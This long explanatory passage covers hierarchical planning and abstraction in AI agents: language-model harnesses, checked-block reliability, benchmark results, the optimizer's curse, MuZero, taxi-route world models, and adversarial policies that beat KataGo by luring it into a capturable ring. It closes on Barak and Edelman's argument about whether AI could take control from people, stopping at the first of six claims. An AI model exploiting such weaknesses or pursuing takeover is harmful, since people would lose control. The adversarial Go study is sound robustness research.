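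Kobayashi and colleagues found that a network can learn to represent subgoals without being trained to plan. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited colored places in a particular order. The networks never received the experts' goals, yet a simple test could identify an expert's current subgoal from a network's internal activity. The researchers could also make a network head for a chosen place by slightly changing this activity about halfway through the network. With a series of such changes, the network completed longer tasks with the places in new orders.

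They then trained a second network to find these changes itself and decide when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that chose among these changes instead of single actions solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. This approach may avoid the collapse of option-critic because the large steps come from predicting recorded behavior instead of maximizing reward. However, the recorded experts already moved from one subgoal to the next, so the experiment doesn't show that such levels would appear in tasks without this structure.

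Both studies fit the conclusion of Nachum and colleagues, since hierarchy helped these agents discover sequences of actions that earn a reward. Neither repeats the shadow-agent test, so they don't show that exploration accounts for most of the benefit. The results with fixed recordings show that exploration can't explain all of the benefit for agents that plan. A planner benefits from its hierarchy each time it faces a new goal, whereas an agent that doesn't plan might be able to discard its hierarchy after training.

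### How far the plans are from the best

So far, the comparisons have mostly been with flat planners. To tell whether an agent is near-maximizing, we need to compare it with the best that any policy could do. In AntMaze, that is probably close to 100% success, because each task comes from a route that an expert controller had walked. H-JEPA's 73% is a large improvement on 18%, but it is still about 27 points below that maximum, in a small simulated maze. Only the four-rooms result, 96%, comes close to the maximum.

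A planner can also have a high success rate while taking slow routes. In AntMaze, the expert took 82 steps on average, while the planner had 350 steps to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.44 after 82 steps but 0.03 after 350. A robot that arrived just before the deadline would count as a success but obtain less than a tenth of the expert's value.

Better subgoals would close only part of the gap. Even when a person supplied the subgoal, HWM's robot arm failed in one attempt out of five. Most of its failures came from errors in judging depth and movements that narrowly missed. HWM also fails more often when the goal is farther away. In Push-T, it failed 11% of the time at 25 steps and 39% at 75 steps.

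## Language-model agents that divide, delegate and summarise

Language-model agents do most of their planning in words, whereas the planners that Zhang and colleagues built for robots search for subgoals among lists of numbers. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, writes its next action, such as a command to run, and reads the result. The text the model can read at one time is its *context*, which has a limited length. The software around the model, called a *harness*, runs the commands and controls what goes into the context.

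On long tasks, every step these agents take can go wrong, and the record of past steps eventually becomes too long to fit into the context or to be of much use. Designers have responded with the same techniques that earlier planners used. Designers build part of the hierarchy into the harness, and the model writes the rest as it works.

### What each part leaves out

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a web shop's records to a new database. The agent writes a five-stage plan and hands one stage, copying the orders, to a second instance of the model, which starts with an empty context and reports only the outcome. When the first agent's context fills up, the harness replaces the oldest part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent also keeps notes on its progress, saves a reusable script, and compares the two databases after each stage.

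| Part | In the web shop | What it abstracts over |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Five stages, without their commands | Time: one stage stands for many actions |
| Subtask for another instance | "Copy the orders" | Time and history: the first agent treats the subtask as one step and never reads the work behind it |
| Summary of old context | Half a page in place of 200 commands and their results | History: many different pasts lead to the same summary |
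| Notes on the current situation | "Accounts done, orders half done" | State: the notes omit most of what is true of the databases |
| Stored skill | A script that copies any table | Time: it works like an option that the agent can reuse |
| Check between stages | Comparing the number of records | Nothing by itself, but it tests whether a stage ended where the plan assumed it would |

Real harnesses combine most of these parts. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent for video games that sees the current screen, its recent history and an overview of its stored memories, skills and helper agents. It then chooses whether to run a skill, call a helper, update its memory or act directly.

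*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes both delegating and summarizing with a single function that selects, from everything generated so far, the text that the model reads next. If the agent has delegated a subproblem, that text is the record of the subproblem alone. If the agent has summarized its earlier work, the text is the summary and everything generated since. A cruder harness shows the model only the most recent text.

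This function is a map from histories to a smaller set of situations, like the one in Hutter's theorem. But a language model can't compute optimal action values when it writes a summary, so it has to guess which details will matter. Suppose the agent learned early on that a nightly program deletes every order without an email address. If the summary omits this, the abstraction leaks, and the agent may copy thousands of orders without email addresses and not notice until the next morning that they were deleted.

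### The arithmetic of checked blocks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The agent could instead divide the work into ten blocks of ten steps, check each block, and repeat any failed block once. A block succeeds at the first attempt 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and fails twice in a row 0.9% of the time (0.096²), so the agent completes it 99.1% of the time. The chance of completing all ten blocks is then 0.991¹⁰, or 91%.

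The improvement depends on the agent having little work to repeat. An agent that checks only at the end and then repeats the entire task once succeeds 60% of the time and takes 163 steps on average, while the agent with ten blocks takes about 110. Simon's watchmaker Hora had the same advantage, since he lost only the unit he was assembling when he was interrupted.

The figure of 91% applies when the check catches every failure, the agent can undo the damage, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Let *h* be the share of failures for which all three conditions hold, and let *b* = 0.904 be the chance that a block succeeds on the first attempt. The agent then completes a block with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*hb*.

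| Share of failures the agent can repair (*h*) | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 91% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 0% | 37% |

In practice, many failures recur when an agent retries the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with a task that the agent fails every time, though a different plan might.

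A fallible check can also do harm by spoiling good work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates when this happens to agents that revise their answers after reading one another's, and the same calculation applies to a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer corrects 20% of the wrong blocks but ruins 10% of the right ones. If 50% of the blocks were right before the review, 55% are right afterwards, but if 90% were right, the share falls to 83%. The reviewer helps only when fewer than about 67% of the blocks are right to begin with, so it would make the agent in our example less reliable.

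More reliable steps reduce the need for blocks. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, an agent with no checks completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, nearly as often as the agent with ten perfectly checked blocks.

### When past mistakes breed new ones

The arithmetic also assumes that the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

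If a model has a constant accuracy of *p* per step and cannot correct mistakes, it can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Nearly all the models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had to answer without reasoning first, its chance of success fell below 50% within 15 turns.

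To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The models lost some accuracy by turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were right, so a long context lowers accuracy by itself. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length, but past errors still made them less accurate.

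This gives delegation and compaction a second advantage, because a new context can leave out the old mistakes. When the researchers removed earlier turns from the record, past errors did less harm. Past errors did not harm models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that a model could complete in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's accuracy was constant from step to step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work, where an agent also has to choose its steps. A correct sum is also the best possible result, whereas the web shop job can be completed in many ways, some far better than others.

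### One agent or several with the same budget

A group of agents usually does more computation than one agent, so it may do better for that reason alone. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

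Dividing work among agents cannot add information. Suppose one agent has the full record and writes a message that another agent uses to answer a question. An agent with the full record could write the same message and answer from it in the same way, so the lowest error rate achievable from the record is never higher than the lowest achievable from the message. The same holds when an agent summarises its own past. A summary can help only because models use long records imperfectly or because the record no longer fits in the context window.

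The experiments agreed with the proof for all but the smallest budget. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average. A chain of agents that worked through a plan one stage at a time scored 37.9%, and the best of the five multi-agent designs, a debate, scored 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best designs scored about 42%, nearly matching the single agent's 42.6%. With only 100 tokens, debate was clearly ahead, but the models could hardly reason on that budget.

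With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models, the chain got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final reply. The chain also got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong, usually because it had considered more possibilities.

Tran and Kiela then replaced part of the context with random text. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30%, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the chain ahead. So dividing the work seems to help when a single agent can no longer tell good information from bad, but not when the context is merely longer.

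Other studies have had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine and found 123 comparisons in which several communicating agents beat one quick answer from a single model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' initial answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation because it required no debate.

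All the agents in these tests started with the same information, which is an important disadvantage for delegation. As the review explains, communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence. A helper that reads a 300-page database manual for the first agent has something new to report. The tests don't measure how much this helps on a job that lasts for days.

Better evidence for delegation comes from tasks with inputs too long to read in one go. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect it, splits it into pieces and calls itself on the pieces. On four kinds of long-context task, this improved on compaction, which summarises the context, by a median of 26% with GPT-5, at comparable cost. It improved on Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, by 13%.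 The advantage over compaction makes sense because a summary can omit details the model later needs, while the stored input remains available.

More levels are not always better. The original experiments allowed one level of calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated them with two other models and reported that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and sharply higher costs. Extra macros slowed the early planning programs in much the same way.

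### One model, two ways of remembering

The most striking evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the median among people who completed that level, so an agent loses points for wandering as well as for failing.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

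| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so it is fairest to compare scores within a row. The second harness scores much higher in every row. It was also about 3.7 times faster, and on games that both solved it used roughly half as many tokens.

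The pattern in the columns suggests that history management limited the scores. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to work out the game again at every turn, and more thinking per turn can partly make up for this. In the Standard harness, scores rise steeply from low to maximum effort, but effort hardly matters when the model keeps its reasoning. Astra also seems able to use a long record. The software developer Simon Willison notes that it scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

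An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction, while producing a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

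Neither comparison proves the point, because both changed two things at once. Astra might have gained nearly everything from keeping its reasoning and almost nothing from compaction, or the reverse. A proper test would switch each on and off separately. OpenAI also trains its models with both features, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them, which could also explain the results. A model trained to write its own notes might do much better there.

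The model matters too. Similar features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, although The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Claude Opus 5 gets 30.16% in the Standard harness, but other companies have since claimed much higher scores for it, with Strands Agents reporting 99.95% and NVIDIA 100%. Strands gave the model tools for running commands and handling files, and NVIDIA credits its entire agent system, so neither result shows how much memory alone contributed. Adding components does not always help, and ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry in its 2026 competition that did best with all its extra parts switched off.

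In one note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", Astra reduced a whole screen to the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced. Astra also built small libraries for each game when ARC Prize let it write programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, added one for fighting and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody gave Astra this hierarchy in advance, so it found workable abstractions for unfamiliar games within the time it had.

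Because the score counts actions, these results measure efficiency as well as completion. But a score of 100% means doing about as well as a typical person who finished, not as well as possible. At maximum effort in the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so the baseline was far from optimal. How far Astra was from the optimum is unknown, because finding out would require knowing how few actions the best possible newcomer would need. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much easier to summarize than most of the world.

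### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely quoted measure of progress on long tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, and an agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent may finish much faster than the human. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

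*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

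The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is above 50%. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, which it later lowered slightly, was 14 and a half hours at 50% reliability but only about one hour at 80%. If the error rate were constant, as in the formula of Sinha and colleagues, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR's estimate was almost fourteen times as long. The gap is probably this large because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, which is also why so many failures repeat.

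The tasks are a demanding test of memory because METR excludes those that an agent could easily split into independent pieces. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays press reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These models did worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue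 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

Agents also do worse on ordinary work than the horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do on real research. Both sets of figures show rapid improvement, but they don't measure the same thing, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the researchers' tasks depend on the rest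 of a project.

Neither set measures how good the work is beyond passing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, few require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes severely. Light penalties make failures easier to undo, which favors agents that check and retry. When resources aren't limited, a wasteful solution can count as much as an efficient one.

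An agent that works in checked blocks is a satisficer because it moves on as soon as a result passes the test, which serves as its aspiration level. In the web shop, a script that copied every record would pass a comparison of record counts even if it made the new database slow. To get close to the best result, the agent would have to keep looking for a faster design after a result had passed, and it could recognize one only with a model of how the shop uses its database.

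## How planning exposes the errors of an abstract model

If the agent in the web shop kept looking for a faster design, it would compare designs by the speed its model predicts, and some of those predictions would be too optimistic. The more designs it compared, the more likely it would be to pick one whose speed the model overestimates. A leak in the abstraction that does little harm when an agent has two options can therefore do a lot of harm when it has thousands.

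### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a courier plans with a map that omits locked gates. Routes through private yards then look shorter than they are, so a courier who searches for the shortest route on the map will often run into gates, while one who picks a route at random seldom will.

Searching has a similar effect even when the model's errors are random and as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose several plans have the same true value, and the model's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error. With ten plans, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans it is too high by 3.2, and with a million by 4.9. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality,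 which implies here that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the average estimates.

If all the plans are equally good, the agent gets less than its model predicted but loses nothing by its choice. It loses value when its model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the courier knows one route well, and the model's estimate of its value, 70, is correct. Many unfamiliar routes are each worth 60, but the model's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 5.

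| Unfamiliar routes compared | Highest estimate among them, on average | Chance that the courier picks one | Real value obtained, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.7 | 21% | 67.9 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 90% | 61.0 |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | Almost 100% | 60.0 |

Here more computation makes the courier worse off, although it always takes the route its model rates highest. The example exaggerates in one respect, because real routes share streets. Their errors are therefore related, so a thousand similar routes offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances to be misled. But if the model were occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the search would find those cases too.

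### Adding a level that made planning worse

The clearest experimental example comes from an attempt to copy HWM, Zhang and colleagues' system for planning with a slow model and a fast one. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a slow model to LeWorldModel, a compact world model that plans from pictures over small movements only. The researchers froze the original network and trained only the new upper level, which represents each stretch of movement as a macro-action of 32 numbers. They tested it mainly on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position.

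The table shows how often each planner succeeded. The last two columns show the researchers' repairs.

| Steps to the goal | Flat planner | Two levels, free search | Two levels, search near training data | The same, keeping its first upper-level plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

With free search, the extra level lowered success at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues first took the subgoals for the 50-step task from recordings of successful runs instead of from the upper level. Success rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could usually achieve a good subgoal.

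They then examined the upper level's predictions over two consecutive macro-actions, measuring how far each predicted state was from the recorded one. With the macro-actions from the recording, the error was 0.081 after the first and 0.216 after the second. With the macro-actions the search chose, the error after the second was only 0.011, so the plan seemed to reach the goal almost perfectly. But the error after the first was 0.347, and that predicted state was the subgoal the lower level had to reach.

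The search scored macro-actions only by their predicted end state, and it could try any list of 32 numbers, including lists that matched no movement in the training data. It found some of these for which the model wrongly predicted an excellent result. The error of 0.347 doesn't by itself prove that the subgoal was bad, because a good plan can differ from the recording. But when the researchers turned such subgoals back into pictures, the pictures showed a blurred block in places it could not easily reach.

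The fix was to collect macro-actions from the training data and restrict the search to small variations on them. This helped at 50 and 75 steps. At 50 steps, the hierarchical planner beat the flat one only when it also used *staged execution*, making its upper-level plan once and working through the subgoals on a fixed schedule. At 75 steps, staged execution lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%.

Each of these figures is the best result from several settings, so the optimizer's curse inflates them too. At 50 steps, the researchers tried three settings of the flat planner and eight of each two-level version. The two-level versions had more chances to score well by luck, which makes the drop from 52.7% to 38.7% more convincing and the rise to 64.0% a little less so.

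Adding a level doesn't always hurt performance in this way. In a second task, moving a cube, the two-level planner with free search did at least as well as the flat one at every distance. HWM itself, with a larger network, did better than a flat planner on Push-T. Caselli and colleagues caution that their result does not show a general limit on hierarchy.

### A model that is accurate near familiar behavior

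Leaks also occur in some of the most successful learned models. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and searches it for good moves. Such methods are meant to produce an abstract model in which planning gives the same results as in the real environment. In line with the principle of value equivalence, MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and the program's own choices, not what the screen or board will look like.

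*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in three environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The predictions were almost exact for a step or two of MuZero's usual behavior. The errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

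The model's errors limit how much the program can improve by planning. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same program learned later. If a better policy doesn't score higher under the model, searching the model more deeply won't show that it is better.

MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its learned policy favors. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the program search freely, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but much less than the same search with a perfect model. (For these tests, the researchers also replaced MuZero's learned estimates of long-term value with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone.)

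The guidance therefore saves computation by pointing to promising actions, and it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed the second effect by showing that the model made smaller errors on sequences from a guided search than on those from a free search.

MuZero still reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. Its model is accurate only near the positions that come up in its own play, but it alternates between planning and playing. As its play improves, it updates the model with the new experience, so the region where it can plan shifts with its play. This takes a great many games, and an agent that can't practice has to rely on the model it already has.

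### Taxi routes with forced detours

An agent can perform almost perfectly until something pushes it off its usual path. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on directions for taxi trips through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. One network was trained only on shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 99% of its routes were valid and 97% were the shortest possible.

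The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes for this network and for another trained on random walks through the city.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
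| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips include at least one. About that share of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a trip fail. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem because a network that always follows the shortest route rarely reaches places where it would have to recover.

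Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks recognized when different routes had led to the same situation. Two trips that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in the same ways, but both networks often treated such trips as different. On a scale from 0 to 1 for recognizing that the trips were equivalent, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50.

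Vafa and colleagues concluded from these results and the impossible streets in the networks' routes that even the random-walk network had not come close to learning the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of that network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they activated the network's representation of an intersection and fed it a move, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of the streets they tested.

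According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position on a map that is largely correct. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true intersection weakens, the network can mistake it for another. Strengthening the true signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

Most of these mistakes are harmless, because the network tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns similarly. If it confuses two of them, a turn that is legal at one is also legal at the other. It makes serious mistakes mainly on trips that have already lasted at least 60 moves and still have at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of training situations but 5.4% of those in a test with distant destinations.

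This explanation may not apply to the shortest-route network, which fails much more easily and which Beckmann and colleagues analyzed in less detail. But it shows that an agent can fail even when its map is accurate. More data about the streets would do little to help a network that already represents them correctly but can't determine its own location.

### Go programs and the positions they misjudge

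An agent can fail in this way even with perfect knowledge of the rules. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, can compute exactly which position a move leads to, but it can't search to the end of the game. It therefore uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from the positions it reaches, and those estimates are badly wrong for some positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such positions by training an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The opponent is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs, so a good policy would win nearly every game against it.

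Deeper search helped only somewhat. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games when it searched a million positions per move, and 72% when it searched ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, adds that KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still estimates a high chance of winning long after the loss is irreversible.

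In the courier example, the agent's own search led it to the model's errors, but in these games the opponent does most of the searching. A rare weakness might never come up by chance, but an opponent that looks for it can exploit it in every game. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

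KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others by training new opponents against each defended program. The table gives results for programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defense | Games won by an opponent trained against it |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions with rings | 56% |
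| Nine rounds of training against newly trained opponents | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One new opponent won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds at a low search setting, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. A program could also learn to beat any particular opponent with fairly little computation, but it then lost to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

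### Repairs and what they depend on

The simplest repair is to replan often, as HWM does after every movement. A mistake still wastes some steps, but the agent doesn't have to follow the rest of a plan that no longer works.

Replanning corrects errors about where the agent is, but the new plan comes from the same model and can contain the same mistake. In Caselli and colleagues' experiment, replanning sometimes lowered the success rate. With free search, two macro-actions per plan and a goal 25 steps away, the planner succeeded 28% of the time when it kept revising its upper-level plan and 91% when it stuck to the first one. A planner that always looks two large steps ahead may keep taking the first step of each new plan and never reach the second. KataGo replans at every move, but because its estimate stays high, it doesn't change course until it is too late.

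Another fix is to stay close to known data, as MuZero does by following its policy and Caselli and colleagues did by limiting the macro-actions. But the agent may then miss a much better plan that is unlike anything it has tried. Known data may also leave out the most important cases. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. For example, a robot whose recordings all begin with a full battery has no data showing that the battery matters.

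An agent can take more risks if it can estimate how uncertain its model is. A common way to estimate this is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree about a plan. The agent then subtracts a penalty from the estimated values of uncertain plans. In the courier example, a penalty of two standard deviations lowers the estimate of every unfamiliar route by 10. With 1,000 such routes, the chance of choosing an unfamiliar one falls from almost 100% to about 3%. With a million, the courier will almost certainly choose one despite the penalty, so an agent that searches more needs a larger penalty.

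The penalty works here because the courier knows which estimates are unreliable. If every plan were equally uncertain, the penalty would lower all their scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Several models can also make the same wrong prediction. If none of them includes the lamp at the depot, they may all give the same probability that the bridge is open, in winter as well as in summer.

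An agent can improve its model in the places where the model is unreliable, instead of avoiding them. One way to do this is *counterexample-guided refinement*, a method from the automatic checking of software and hardware. The agent tests an abstract plan in a more detailed model or in the real world. If the plan fails, the agent finds the first step where the result differs from the prediction, adds a detail that separates the situations the abstraction wrongly merged there, and plans again. This is like solving a maze by adding to the map only the obstacles that a plan runs into.

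The courier might find the bridge closed, notice that the lamp had been off, and split "at the depot" into two states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. It adds only the detail that mattered and still ignores the rest of the city. In a problem with finitely many states, this process must end, because at worst the agent separates every state. But the agent may need so many details that the abstract model barely reduces computation. The nine rounds of Go training followed a similar pattern. Each new opponent provided counterexamples, and the program still had weaknesses at the end.

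Refinement also requires the agent to notice that something went wrong. A courier easily notices a closed bridge, but if it takes the ring road needlessly, it gets no counterexample to learn from. It would sometimes have to try the road that its model rates lower to discover that this road is better.

To benefit from a mistake, the agent must also survive it. The delivery robot that ignores its battery may stop for good in the corridor, unable to use what it has learned. Testing plans in a detailed simulator avoids this danger, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce.

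### How this differs from satisficing

An agent with a leaky model and a satisficer can both fall far short of the best possible result, but only the satisficer does so because it stops searching early. Even in the games it lost, KataGo was still searching for the strongest move it could find.

Satisficing only partly protects an agent from choosing overrated plans. Suppose a courier considers only the unfamiliar routes, all worth 60, and accepts the first with an estimate of at least 65. The estimate for the accepted route is too high by 7.6 on average, however many other routes there are. If the courier instead compares 1,000 routes and takes the one with the highest estimate, the average error is 16.2, and with a million routes it is 24.3. But a satisficer that requires an estimate of at least 75 overrates its choice by 16.4 on average, about as much as a maximizer that compares 1,000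 routes.

The two kinds of agent also respond differently to more computing power and to a better model. More computing power makes no difference to a satisficer that has already found an acceptable plan. It leads the other agent to search further, which helps if the search corrects the model's estimates, as it partly did in Go, and hurts if the search finds more plans that the model overrates. Correcting the model can help this second agent without any change in how it chooses plans. If KataGo's network learned to judge rings of stones correctly, for example, KataGo would start to win the games it now loses by misjudging them. A satisficer whose model was already accurate would have to raise its standard to do better.

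## Whether coarse descriptions make the far future predictable

Even an agent with an excellent model can fail to predict a chaotic world, because tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), a paper on AI risk, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this fact to argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns for long-term plans, so AI systems with only short-term goals will provide most of the power of AI. An agent that plans over coarse descriptions might avoid these diminishing returns if averages and slow trends stay predictable after the details have become unpredictable.

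### The case for short-term AI

Barak and Edelman question a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world from people. They accept that AI will become far better than people in many fields, but they think the contest that matters is between AI systems with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals. Designing a bridge or writing a program is a short-term goal in their sense, because others can judge the result on its own merits. Leading a company or a country involves long-term goals, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Their thought experiment compares a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI.

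In their view, people lose control only if powerful AI with long-term goals exists and, in several key domains, no other kind of AI is powerful. They make six claims against the second condition:

1. Skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows.
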